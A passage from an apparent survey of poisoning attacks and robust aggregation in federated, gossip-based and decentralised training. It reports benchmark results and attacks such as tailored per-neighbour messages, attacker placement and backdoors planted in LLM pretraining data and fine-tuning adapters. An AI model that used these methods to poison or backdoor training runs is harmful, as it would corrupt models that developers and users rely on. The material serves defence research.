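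Li and colleagues measured the effect with their benchmark suite, Blades. They trained a ten-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 20% of peers running ALIE. The table gives test accuracy. DnC finds the main direction in which updates differ and drops those that stand out most along it. ClippedClustering limits the size of updates and groups similar ones.

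| Rule | No momentum | Momentum at the server | Momentum at each peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 73.5% | 59.9% | 85.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 66.7% | 41.3% | 81.7% |
| Median | 27.9% | 14.3% | 52.2% |
| DnC | 68.6% | 50.0% | 83.6% |
| ClippedClustering | 73.2% | 41.5% | 83.1% |

Momentum at each peer helped every rule, but momentum at the server made things worse, probably because the server applies it after the attackers' bias has entered the result and so carries that bias into later rounds. No robust rule beat plain averaging in any column. Plain averaging is still a poor choice, because one peer can ruin it with a crude attack, but the results show that a defence against crude attacks can leave a system worse off against subtle ones.

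### The one-half limit, and the error that remains below it

An aggregation rule that uses only the updates cannot tolerate half or more of the peers being malicious. The attackers can send exactly what honest peers would send if they were training a different model. When half of the peers are malicious, the aggregator receives two consistent groups of updates of equal size and cannot determine from the updates which group is honest.

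Individual rules have stricter limits. *SoK* lists the conditions $2f+1<n$ for the median and trimmed mean, $2f+2<n$ for Krum, and $4f+3\le n$ for Bulyan, which runs Krum repeatedly and then trims each parameter. With 20 peers, these rules tolerate at most nine, eight and four attackers respectively. A rule can tolerate attackers making up half or more of the peers only if it has some other source of trust. In FLTrust, for example, the server trains on its own small, clean dataset. It weights each peer's update by how closely its direction matches that of the server's update, gives zero weight to any that point the opposite way, and rescales the rest to the size of its own update.

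Even with few attackers, some error remains if honest peers hold different data. Suppose ten peers each report a number, and the aggregator wants the average of the honest ones. Eight report 0 and two report 1. If the two are attackers, the right answer is 0. But the attackers may instead be two of the eight that reported 0. The honest reports are then six zeros and two ones, and the right answer is 0.25. The aggregator receives the same ten numbers either way, so whatever it answers will be wrong by at least 0.125 in one of the two cases. More rounds don't help, because the reports stay the same. Repeating the calculation for any $n$ and $f$ gives

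$$\text{squared error} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\cdot\zeta^2,$$

where $\zeta^2$ is the variance of the honest peers' values. In training, those values are gradients. The error is zero if all honest peers agree, and it grows without limit as $f$ approaches half of $n$.

Real rules usually do worse than this minimum. In an example from González and colleagues, three honest peers send 1, 4 and 7 for one parameter, and an attacker sends −4. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and returns 2.5, although the honest average is 4. Krum can lose even more, because it keeps one peer's update and discards the rest. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that, with 1,000 peers holding unequal data from CIFAR-10, Krum reached 46.9% accuracy in ordinary training, against 86.6% for plain averaging and 86.2% for Multi-Krum.

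Federated learning cannot avoid this problem because its data stay on people's own devices. The organiser of an open language-model run, however, can give every peer a random sample of the same text, which makes honest updates more alike and poisoned ones harder to disguise.

### What the benchmark suites found

Blades is the oldest of the suites, and its results are now mainly of historical interest. Li and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), each split among 60 peers, and motion-sensor readings from 30 people carrying phones. They varied the share of malicious peers from 0% to 40%. Older aggregation rules, such as the median and trimmed mean, lost accuracy steadily under ALIE and similar attacks, while newer rules that combine several techniques lost less.

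Their most relevant finding for decentralised training is that a rule's tolerance can depend on whether peers train locally between exchanges. In one set of runs, peers shared a gradient at every step. In the other, they trained for 20 local steps before sending a combined update, much as DiLoCo peers do. On Fashion-MNIST with a gradient shared at every step, attackers that reversed the sign of their gradients had little effect on any rule, even at 30% of peers. With 20 local steps, the same attack disrupted four of the six rules at 15%, and DnC failed at 5%. ALIE, however, did less harm with local steps. So a tolerance measured with an exchange at every step may not hold for a run that exchanges pseudo-gradients.

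Crude noise also made four aggregation rules fail on Fashion-MNIST with only 10% attackers. It set off a chain reaction in which honest peers' own gradients became enormous. Two common techniques, capping gradient size and normalising the values inside the network, stabilised training. Part of a system's robustness can therefore come from ordinary engineering choices unrelated to its aggregation rule.

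FLPoison, the 2025 suite behind *SoK*, is broader. It tests 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with and without several local passes through the data, and with equal and unequal data, for a total of 2,040 settings. It trains LeNet-5, a very small network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The next table averages over these settings. Sabotage is overall accuracy under eight attacks that aim to reduce it, so higher is better. The last two columns give the success rate of seven targeted attacks, nearly all of them backdoors, so lower is better.

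| Rule | Accuracy under sabotage, MNIST | Accuracy under sabotage, CIFAR-10 | Targeted attack success, MNIST | Targeted attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Centred clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% | 74.1% | 59.8% |
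| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10. Under sabotage, FLTrust and DnC stayed closest to these accuracies. Krum was worse than plain averaging on MNIST, but it was among the best at keeping backdoors out. FLTrust let through almost half of the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10.

Unequal data lowered accuracy by more than the choice of rule could recover. When peers exchanged gradients at every step on MNIST, the median rule kept 91.9% accuracy under sabotage with evenly mixed data, but only 52.3% with unequal data. FLTrust's accuracy fell less, from 95.4% to 88.3%. *SoK* concludes that almost no robust defence exists for unequal data.

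In FLPoison's CIFAR-10 tests, the subtle attack ALIE barely reduced accuracy, from 71.2% to 70.1%, while random noise cut it to 50.3%. *SoK* attributes ALIE's weak result to the formula for $z$, which gave values too small to matter on that dataset. Blades had found ALIE among the most damaging attacks on the same dataset, but the Blades sample code shifts each parameter by a full standard deviation, far more than the 0.25 that the formula gives for 10 attackers among 50. This difference in strength may account for much of the disagreement.

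The two suites also give conflicting results for reversed signs. In FLPoison, this attack was weaker when peers trained locally for longer. On evenly mixed MNIST data, accuracy averaged 81.4% with longer local training and 51.5% with an exchange at every step. The results probably conflict because the suites implement the attack differently. A Blades attacker reverses every local gradient and so moves towards a higher loss for 20 steps, whereas a FLPoison attacker trains normally and reverses the finished update. Anyone who reports a tolerance to "sign flipping" should therefore say which version they tested.

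FLPoison tested training on MNIST with 5, 10 and 24 attackers among 50 peers. As the number of attackers rose from 5 to 24, average accuracy under attack fell by about 35% for Krum and about 1% for FLTrust and DnC. Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, where $f$ is the number of attackers and $n$ the number of peers. With 50 peers, 24 is the smallest number of attackers that violates this condition, so part of Krum's drop comes from using it outside its guarantee.

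Some of the better defences are also slow. In the same benchmark, DnC took 735 times as long per round as plain averaging, compared with 15 to 53 times for simpler statistical rules such as the median and Krum. The benchmark used a tiny network, and with billions of parameters even the simpler rules would add noticeable computing time.

ByzFL (González and colleagues, 2025) is mainly a toolkit, with ten robust rules and four ways of preparing updates, including nearest-neighbour mixing. Its one published demonstration used ten honest peers, two attackers and the most unequal data setting. The trimmed mean, with clipping and nearest-neighbour mixing applied first, did well against a version of ALIE tuned to do the most damage, but poorly against the other two attacks. This single demonstration isn't enough to rank the rules.

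### How realistic are the tests?

The best-known criticism of this research, by Shejwalkar and colleagues, is that it assumes far too many attackers. Attack papers often gave the adversary up to 25% of devices, and defence papers up to 50%. For Google's phone keyboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean controlling 250 million phones. They argued that realistic shares are much smaller and concluded that federated learning is robust in practice. With 1% malicious devices, attacks on robust rules lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most of their settings. Capping the size of each update worked about as well as the sophisticated rules.

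Their figures for plain averaging are less comforting than that conclusion. With one malicious device in 10,000, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 73.4% on a set of handwritten characters and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records, losses an operator might well call serious. Their stronger result is that capping the size of updates, which takes little computation, removes most of the harm.

Later work has only partly accepted this criticism. *SoK* objects that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only small numbers of attackers, leaving the effect of larger groups unclear. Khan and colleagues, who include Shejwalkar, still used 20% malicious clients by default because earlier studies had, which makes their results easier to compare with those studies but no more realistic. The argument about phones also applies poorly to a small open network, where one attacker among 20 peers is already 5% of the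 network.

A more worrying weakness is that most tests use no attack tailored to the defence. Li and colleagues tried a simple tailored attack against SignGuard, a rule that looks for unusual proportions of positive and negative values. SignGuard had stopped the ALIE attack, but when they reversed half of the signs before calculating it, the proportion stayed normal and the attack got through.

Yue and colleagues tested defences when the server doesn't know how many attackers there are or what methods they use. Different groups of attackers may use different attacks in the same round, or send decoys to draw attention from the others. At least one attack defeated each existing defence they tried. They then built a hybrid defence that chooses among several rules as training proceeds, which improved both average and worst-case results. They also built a new attack, Trapsetter, that steers the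 model to nearby parameter values where it performs badly. Its impact was 5 to 15% greater than that of the best earlier attacks, even against the hybrid defence. These results give little reason to treat a published tolerance figure as final.

### Does robustness conflict with learning?

Raynal and Troncoso (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, May 2025) argue that better rules cannot fix the problem. They divide defences into those that measure an update's distance from some reference and those that test how the model behaves after applying it. A distance rule accepts every update within a threshold. A small threshold limits how much honest peers can learn from one another, while a large one lets attackers move the model in a few rounds. An attacker can also stay under any threshold in every round and let the changes add up.

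One experiment used 20 peers, two of them attackers who tried to force every parameter of an MNIST classifier to zero. The defences were Multi-Krum, a cap on update size, and a version of centred clipping in which each peer measures distance from its own update. With unequal data, no defence let the peers learn, and the attack still advanced. With evenly mixed data, the peers did learn and the attack advanced more slowly. The results for clipping also varied with its radius. At a radius of 0.5, the attack advanced very slowly, but the peers learned nothing in 50 passes through the data even when there was no attack. At a radius of 5, honest training was fast, but the attackers had almost full control by the end.

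One of their examples also shows how a summary score can hide an attack. Ten peers, two of them malicious, trained a model to predict diabetes. The final error rate of 32% matched the best result in the study that proposed the system. But the attacked models predicted "no diabetes" for every patient, and the error looked low only because most patients in the test did not have the disease.

Testing how an update behaves requires data, and one argument is that a peer with enough data to judge others' updates accurately could have trained a good model alone. In a test with ten peers, a peer that held 10% of the MNIST training images accepted about a third of the harmful updates. No peer in that test was trying to cheat, so a deliberate attacker would probably get more harmful updates accepted.

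The theory convincingly shows that a peer that needs the others' knowledge can't filter perfectly, but it is less informative about how much harm remains when filtering is imperfect. The claim that small changes add up also needs a qualification for sabotage, where the damage may level off because honest gradients push the model back once it gets worse at its main task. Honest gradients don't counteract a backdoor in this way, because it leaves performance on ordinary inputs unchanged.

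The conflict is also weaker where peers contribute computing power and not private data. Raynal and Troncoso acknowledge that a participant with enough data to judge updates might still gain efficiency from working with others. For a large language model, that gain is the main reason to decentralise. An organiser that holds all the text could set aside a clean sample and score each update against it, as FLTrust does. This requires extra computing in every round and a server that everyone has to trust. FLTrust's results come from small image classifiers, so they don't show whether a modest sample of text would be enough to judge updates to a model with billions of parameters.

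## How does tolerance change when peers exchange updates without a server?

Removing the server usually lowers the fraction of attackers a run can tolerate, because each honest peer has to filter updates using only the few it receives. If 20 of 100 participants send malicious updates, a server that collects all 100 still has 80 good ones, while a peer with four neighbours may have none because all four are malicious. How far tolerance falls depends on who is connected to whom, where the attackers sit, and whether peers can check that an attacker sent everyone the same update.

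### How gossip learning works

In gossip learning, a graph determines which peers exchange models. After each round of local training, a peer replaces its model with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours':

$$\theta_i^{+} = \sum_{j \in N(i)\cup\{i\}} w_{ij}\,\theta_j$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of peer $i$'s neighbours, and the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to one. A common choice is $w_{ij} = 1/(1+\max(d_i,d_j))$, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours peer $i$ has. The remaining weight goes to the peer's own model. In a ring every peer has two neighbours, so its own model and each neighbour's model get a weight of one third.

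Each peer averages a different set of models, so the peers end a round with different models. In a ring of ten, an update needs five rounds to reach the opposite side. Adding links speeds this up but uses more bandwidth, since every link carries a full model in each direction each round. Counted this way, as in *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026), six peers in a ring send 12 models a round, and six fully connected peers send 30.

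### Two attackers around one peer

Suppose peers numbered 1 to 10 form a ring, and peers 4 and 6 are attackers. A server taking the median of all ten updates would easily withstand 20% attackers, but in the ring both of peer 5's neighbours are malicious. If honest values are about 1.0 and the attackers send −10, peer 5 takes the median of −10, −10 and its own 1.0, which is −10. The other seven honest peers get a median of about 1.0, because peers 3 and 7 have only one malicious neighbour each and the rest have none.

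Giving peer 5 a direct link to peer 10 would not be enough, because attackers would still supply two of its four values, and no rule that relies on the updates alone can tolerate attackers supplying half of them. If peer 5 also had a link to peer 1, the honest values would outnumber the attackers' values three to two. In general, a peer that might have all $f$ attackers as neighbours needs at least $2f$ neighbours. In a network of 100 peers with 20 attackers, each peer would therefore need at least 40 links.

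### Telling different peers different things

An attacker in a gossip network can also tailor its message to each neighbour. Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, built two attacks on this. In the *state-override* attack, the attacker $b$ wants every peer to end up with a model $\theta_{\text{target}}$ of its choice, so it sends peer $i$

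$$\theta_{b,i} = \frac{\theta_{\text{target}} - \sum_{j\ \text{honest}} w_{ij}\theta_j}{w_{ib}}.$$

Suppose an attacker wants each peer's average to be zero. One peer averages its own value of 1.0 with 1.2 from an honest neighbour and one value from the attacker, so the attacker sends −2.2. Another peer averages 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and the attacker's value, so the attacker sends it −3.0. Both averages are then exactly zero, which the attacker could not have achieved by sending both peers the same value.

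The *sandtrap* attack isolates one victim. The attacker sends the victim a value that cancels what its honest neighbours contributed, so the victim learns only from its own data. It sends everyone else a harmless average that leaves the victim out.

Raynal and colleagues tested both attacks in a network of eight honest peers and one attacker, where each honest peer defended itself with centred clipping around its own model. The peers trained a digit classifier on MNIST, with the images divided among them by digit. They were connected either as a torus (a grid with wrapped edges) or as a dumbbell (two clusters joined by a narrow bridge). The table gives accuracy after 300 passes through the data, using a fixed clipping radius.

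| | Torus | Dumbbell |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.0% | 80.8% |
| State override, all honest peers | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Sandtrap, the victim | 9.2% | 9.0% |
| Sandtrap, the other honest peers | 49.4% | 35.3% |

One attacker in nine was enough to replace every model in the network, because its neighbours passed the damage on. Setting the radius from the spread of honest models, as the theory behind this defence recommends, made things worse because the attack widened that spread. In one case, the radius became up to 1,000 times as large as in an undisturbed run. The test favours the attacker, who sees every message, and dividing the data by class makes honest peers look very different from one another.

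### Sampling a few random peers each round

If attackers can surround a peer, one remedy is to keep changing its neighbours. El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, propose robust pull-based epidemic learning (RPEL). In each round a peer takes a local training step, picks $s$ other peers at random, requests their models, and combines them with its own using a robust rule. Peers must request models because attackers could flood every honest peer in every round if peers chose whom to send their models to.

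The number of attackers in a sample varies by luck, so the sample has to be large enough that even an unlucky one has an honest majority. El Mrini and colleagues choose $s$ by simulation. For each candidate size they draw a sample for every honest peer in every round of a run and note the largest number of attackers that turns up in any of them, $\hat f$. They repeat this a few times, keep the highest $\hat f$, and select the smallest $s$ for which

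$$\frac{\hat f}{s+1} < \frac12,$$

where the extra one is the peer's own model. They call this ratio the *effective adversarial fraction*.

With 100 peers, ten attackers and $s = 15$, a sample contains 1.5 attackers on average, but the simulation gives $\hat f = 7$, or 7 of 16 models. By direct calculation, the chance that any honest peer draws eight or more attackers at some point in 200 rounds is about 2.6%. An 11th attacker would push the simulated ratio past one half.

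The sample size barely grows with the network. With 100,000 peers, a tenth of them attackers, $s = 30$ was enough for a 200-round run in simulations. That may be slightly optimistic, since by direct calculation at least one peer would still lose its honest majority in about 6% of runs, and five simulations can easily miss that. The paper's theoretical formula gives 42 for 99% confidence, and each tenfold increase in peers adds only about five. At $s = 30$ the network sends 3 million models a round, against about 10 billion if everyone exchanged with everyone. A fixed graph guaranteed to tolerate the same attackers would need about 20,000 neighbours per peer, or 2 billion models a round.

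El Mrini and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers, using nearest-neighbour mixing followed by a trimmed mean as the robust rule. They tested it against reversed updates, inner-product manipulation and ALIE. The attackers saw the honest models and sent each peer a different message.

| Data | Peers | Attackers | Sampled per round | Most attackers in a sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
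| MNIST | 100 | 10 | 15 | 7 of 16 |
| MNIST | 30 | 6 | 15 | 6 of 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 3 | 6 | 3 of 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 3 | 19 (everyone) | 3 of 20 |

RPEL's accuracy on MNIST stayed very high under all three attacks. On CIFAR-10 it was close to 75% with six sampled peers, about the same as with all 19. On MNIST, RPEL was more robust than three defences designed for fixed graphs, given the same number of links and randomly placed attackers. The difference was clearest when links were few, and RPEL's worst-performing honest peer did consistently better.

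In the second and third settings, a peer could draw every attacker in the network and still have an honest majority, so only the 100-peer run tests the probabilistic argument. That run had 200 rounds and two random seeds. The method also assumes that any peer can reach any other equally easily and that all peers work in step. El Mrini and colleagues point out that, without a common clock, attackers could answer requests late to slow everyone down.

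For large models, the bandwidth saving is less impressive than it looks. A peer that samples 15 others downloads 15 complete models a round, while an efficient all-reduce sends about two models' worth of data per peer. All-reduce cannot use a robust rule, though, because peers see only partial sums.

### Where the attackers sit

Most tests on fixed graphs put the attackers in random or arbitrary positions. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, asked how much worse an attacker could do by choosing. They score a set of attackers $\mathcal B$ by how much of its influence reaches the honest peers $\mathcal H$ over $T$ rounds:

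$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\,\mathbf 1_{\mathcal H}^{\top}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} W^t\Big)\mathbf 1_{\mathcal B}$$

$W$ is the table of gossip weights. An entry of $W^t$ is the weight that one peer's model carries in another's after $t$ rounds, so the formula adds up all the weight that attackers' models carry in honest peers' models and averages it. It can be computed from the graph alone, without a training run.

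On the ring of ten, two rounds give the following scores.

| Attackers at | Average exposure, $\Phi_2$ | Attackers' share of the worst-placed peer's average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 0.19 | 1/3 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.31 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.33 | 1/3 |

Attackers do the most damage on average when they spread out, and the most damage to a single victim when they cluster around peer 5. A defender who tests only one of these placements can miss the damage caused by the other.

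In their main experiments, Gabrielli and Tolomei had 50 peers, five of them attackers, train a small MNIST classifier for 30 rounds with plain averaging. They used six kinds of graph with four to five links per peer on average. In the next table, "chosen" means the attacker placement that their best search procedure found. The figures are averages over honest peers and five seeds.

| Graph | Accuracy lost, random placement | Accuracy lost, chosen | Backdoor success, random placement | Backdoor success, chosen |
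|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of tight groups | 18.2 points | 21.2 points | 38.6% | 44.0% |
| Linked groups (dragonfly) | 19.8 | 20.8 | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| A few hubs (scale-free) | 14.1 | 20.5 | 19.7% | 59.5% |
| Loose communities | 16.1 | 21.3 | 27.2% | 64.7% |
| Core and periphery | 13.1 | 20.8 | 17.0% | 60.6% |
| Links between nearby peers | 15.2 | 20.6 | 32.3% | 48.9% |

Placement mattered most where a few peers had many more connections than the rest, because a random draw of five peers usually misses them. It also mattered much more for the backdoor. The accuracy columns come from a crude attack that added a perturbation 64 times the size of the model, which any cap on update size would remove.

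The backdoor results also hold when the network is defended. Under the BALANCE defence, each peer ignores neighbours whose models are too far from its own. Gabrielli and Tolomei reran BALANCE on its original test graphs, with 20 peers and four attackers, and changed only which peers were malicious. Backdoor success rose from 39.2% to 99.8% on a random graph and from 16.0% to 82.4% on a ring. In some cases the backdoor succeeded more often under BALANCE than under plain averaging, perhaps because BALANCE filtered out honest neighbours while the attackers stayed just within the allowed distance.

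Researchers disagree about whether denser graphs are safer. Raynal and colleagues found that they were. With plain averaging, honest peers drifted furthest apart in a ring and least when all of them were connected. *SONAR* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the MLSys conference, compared graphs on image-recognition tasks and suggests the opposite. In its supplement, *Benchmarking topology and collaboration in Decentralized Machine Learning*, one or four malicious peers sent bad weights or trained on wrong labels, which harmed dense graphs most and regular sparse graphs less.

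The two experiments probably differ in what the extra links did. Raynal and colleagues added links only between honest peers and kept the attacker's number of neighbours fixed, so each honest peer had more good updates to dilute the bad one. If every peer gains links, the attackers gain them too and reach more of the network in one round. A sparse graph then limits how far the damage spreads. Gabrielli and Tolomei saw this on a ring, where a backdoor from a single source faded within a few hops. An open network that lets anyone connect to anyone resembles the case where attackers also gain links.

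Yuan and colleagues found that, without attackers, sparse graphs could match dense ones with much less communication. But when peers chose their most similar neighbours, pairs kept selecting each other, stopped learning from the rest, and often did worse than peers that chose at random. Defences such as BALANCE also favour similar neighbours, so a test should check whether these defences narrow what honest peers learn.

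Sparse graphs also slow training. Li, Cao and Song report in *Improving the Robustness-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning over Sparse Networks* that the time existing attack-resistant methods need to get past the slow early phase scales with $(1-\lambda)^{-6}$. Here $1-\lambda$ is the spectral gap, which measures how fast gossip spreads information. Going from ten to 20 peers in a ring cuts the gap to about a quarter, which multiplies this bound by roughly 3,500. Real runs may do much better than the bound, but the bound explains why few people would train on a large ring.

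### Agreeing on one set of updates

Consensus protocols make all honest peers aggregate the same updates. DFL-C, the design in *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions*, does this for $n$ peers with at most $f$ attackers, where $n \ge 3f+1$. Each peer broadcasts its update, and the others repeat what they received. Peers accept an update only once $n-f$ peers have repeated the same version. With ten peers and three attackers, the threshold is seven. Any two groups of seven share at least four members, so at least one shared member is honest. Honest peers repeat only one version, so an attacker that sends two versions cannot get both accepted.

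The peers then vote on which updates to include. The agreed set has at least seven updates, of which at most three are malicious, so most are honest. Every peer runs the same calculation on this set, weighting the updates by trust scores from past behaviour, and gets the same model.

In tests with ten peers, some of which flipped labels, the DFL-C model reached 88.6% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. Under BALANCE, where each peer had five neighbours and at most one of them was malicious, peers averaged 82% and ranged from 75% to 87%. With very uneven data, DFL-C reached 68.3%, while BALANCE peers averaged 55% and the worst reached 35%. Both defences kept the success rate of backdoor attacks near zero, though the BALANCE attackers were not placed to do the most harm.

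During consensus, each peer's message count grows with the square of the number of peers, and the tests covered only small networks. Consensus took tens of milliseconds for a tiny model but seconds to tens of seconds for models the size of ResNet, an image classifier with tens of millions of parameters at most. The paper calls this minimal next to training time, which is true on its Raspberry Pi computers, where a training round took one to four hours. On its GPU machines a round took three to ten seconds, so agreement could take longer than training. *Giskard* (2026) aims to reduce message traffic with a serverless protocol that resists attackers and hides individual contributions. Each peer's traffic grows only with a power of the logarithm of the network's size.

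### Is a run safer with a server?

Carmela Troncoso's group at EPFL in Switzerland argues that peer-to-peer learning can never be more robust than learning through a server. A server gives each of $n$ participants an equal $1/n$ influence, while a gossip peer with four neighbours gives each about a quarter. A participant in a gossip network can also single out a victim, whereas an update sent through a server affects everyone alike. Raynal and colleagues conclude that a gossip network is only as robust as its least protected member. An attacker there also sees its neighbours' individual updates, which help it design an attack, while a server would show it only the combined result. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, had already argued that this access lets an ordinary participant extract as much private data as a server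 could.

A server can run any aggregation rule that peers can run, and on more updates. If all the peers are connected, an attacker has no more influence than it would through a server, but it can still do things that a server would prevent, and total traffic among $n$ peers grows with $n^2$ instead of $n$. With plain averaging and nine fully connected peers, an attacker that sent each peer a slightly noisy copy of that peer's own update did more harm than the equivalent attack through a server.

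Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2024) present *DART*, a toolkit for poisoning tests on serverless networks. They compared training with and without a server on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and similarly concluded that the shape of the network is crucial to how far poison spreads. Only four of the 27 defences they survey were designed for serverless training.

The case that removing the server lowers tolerance is stronger than the evidence that it lowers it by much. When Raynal and colleagues repeated the noisy attack with robust aggregation, fully connected peers stayed above 75% accuracy and came very close to the server's result, but peers in a ring still failed. RPEL gets much of the benefit of full connection without the traffic, and its theoretical error from differences in honest peers' data grows with the attacker fraction at the same rate as the best possible with a server.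 El Mrini and colleagues accept that attackers are stronger when they can send each peer something different. DFL-C prevents this, but it tolerates only a third of peers being malicious, while a server can in theory tolerate almost half.

Robust rules are not always worth using in a gossip network, either. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean* studies attackers that follow the training procedure but use wrong labels.

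That 2026 paper shows that the error of robust rules then depends on the shape of the network, while the error of a plain weighted average does not. These attackers can do only limited harm, so the weighted average can be the better choice, though it remains useless against anyone who sends arbitrary numbers.

The comparison also assumes the server is honest. An attacker who controls the server controls the model, whatever rule the server is supposed to run. Feng and colleagues see removing this single point of failure as the main advantage of training without a server. The advantage is smaller in a network that still relies on a trusted coordinator to admit peers or assign work, because whoever takes over the coordinator can fill the network with attackers.

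## How is poisoning tested in the training of large language models?

Most published tolerance figures come from small image classifiers whose peers exchange complete updates. Training a large language model gives an attacker more to tamper with. A malicious peer may corrupt the training text, the updates it sends, the signals passed between pipeline stages, or the answers that peers write for one another during reinforcement learning. Each needs its own test, because a defence against one usually does not protect against the others.

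### Training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that the threat from poisoned pretraining data does not shrink as models grow. Earlier work had suggested that it did, because it assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount for a large model. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text of each. The documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted a rise above 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents the rise passed 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

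Those 250 documents hold about 420,000 tokens (word fragments), which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The percentage fell more than twentyfold while the effect stayed about the same. In experiments that needed less compute, the team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned documents the model had been trained on. Packing these documents densely into batches made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned text.

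This makes the attacker fraction a poor measure of the threat to a decentralised run. Suppose 1,000 equal peers train the 13-billion-parameter model and each chooses its own text. Each peer processes 260 million tokens, so the poison that worked in the experiment would fill 0.16% of one peer's share. If the peers average their gradients at every step and every document counts equally, the result is the same as if one cluster had trained on all the text, so one malicious peer in 1,000 could be enough. A robust aggregation rule would have little to detect, since that peer's updates come almost entirely from ordinary documents. An attacker who plants the documents on public web pages that the organiser later collects needs no peer, so the attacker fraction is zero.

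The outcome is harder to predict when peers exchange pseudo-gradients. A peer might learn the backdoor during its local steps, but averaging would then divide its contribution by the number of peers. Souly and colleagues did not test this case.

Testers should therefore report how many poisoned documents they used, and keep that number fixed as they scale up. Holding the share at 0.0035% instead would put about 5,400 poisoned documents into the largest run, over 20 times as many as the attack needs. A lower percentage may also go with a stronger attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that, in small open-weight models, diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen the poison's effect.

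The near-constant number of poisoned documents may not hold in general. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German, and their largest model is small by current standards. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoors.

### Updates and adapters

No controlled experiment from 2026 appears to have poisoned the pseudo-gradients of a DiLoCo-style language-model run and measured the damage. This is a large gap, because the biggest open runs exchange these updates. In *Covenant-72B* (2026), anyone could join the training of a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, and a system called Gauntlet scored the updates that participants sent. The finished model was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size, but a live run like this doesn't measure how much poisoning the training can tolerate.

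The closest experiment is in *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoors in federated learning. Its clients train locally before sending updates, so the updates have the same form as pseudo-gradients. Attackers controlled 10% of the clients for 200 rounds and then stopped. In an older type of language model trained on Reddit posts, and in a model that classifies the sentiment of tweets, the backdoor worked more than 95% of the time and kept working for the next 200 rounds. Performance on the main task barely changed. The attack enlarges the malicious update so that it survives averaging, so a limit on update size would probably weaken it.

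DiLoCo might be more vulnerable to poisoning than the training setup in this benchmark. Its outer optimiser uses momentum, and Li and colleagues found that server-side momentum made a subtle attack on image classifiers more damaging. It is unclear whether the same happens with language models and a few dozen peers, but a modest experiment could settle the question.

The evidence is better for fine-tuning. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), 16 peers adapted a chat model without a server. Each peer trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters on top of a frozen model, and averaged it with its neighbours' adapters. One peer planted a backdoor that made the model refuse any request containing a trigger word. By the last round, the worst-affected honest peer refused 78% of such requests, compared with 5% in a run with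 no attacker. The backdoor's success stayed close to 5% for the first twelve rounds, so a test that short would have missed it.

In the CHORUS defence, each peer tests the adapters it receives. It prompts each adapter with an example of a refusal and measures how readily the adapter copies it, since a backdoored adapter copies refusals far more often than a clean one. All the peers that received the same adapter then vote on it. A second test collects refusal phrases that the adapter may have memorised and checks whether prompting with those phrases changes the adapter's behaviour less than the receiver's own. The two tests missed 10% and 8% of the attacker's updates when used alone, but none when used together, and the combination wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. Average backdoor success among the attacker's neighbours fell from 48–63% to at most 2.2%.

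CHORUS needs an honest majority in every neighbourhood, and it checks only for refusals. It would therefore miss poisoning meant to make the model comply with harmful requests or insert flawed code.

### Signals between pipeline stages

*Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, ICML 2024) was the first paper to describe the problem in pipelines in detail. Many organisers have the resources for only one pipeline, so each stage receives one set of activations and has nothing to compare it with. Even with several pipelines, activations depend on the text being processed and vary more than gradients do, so their average is a poor guide to what any one of them should be. Checking once per round is not enough either, because participants can cheat at every handover between stages.

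Later layers may also amplify a small distortion until it sets off an alarm at an honest worker several stages further on.

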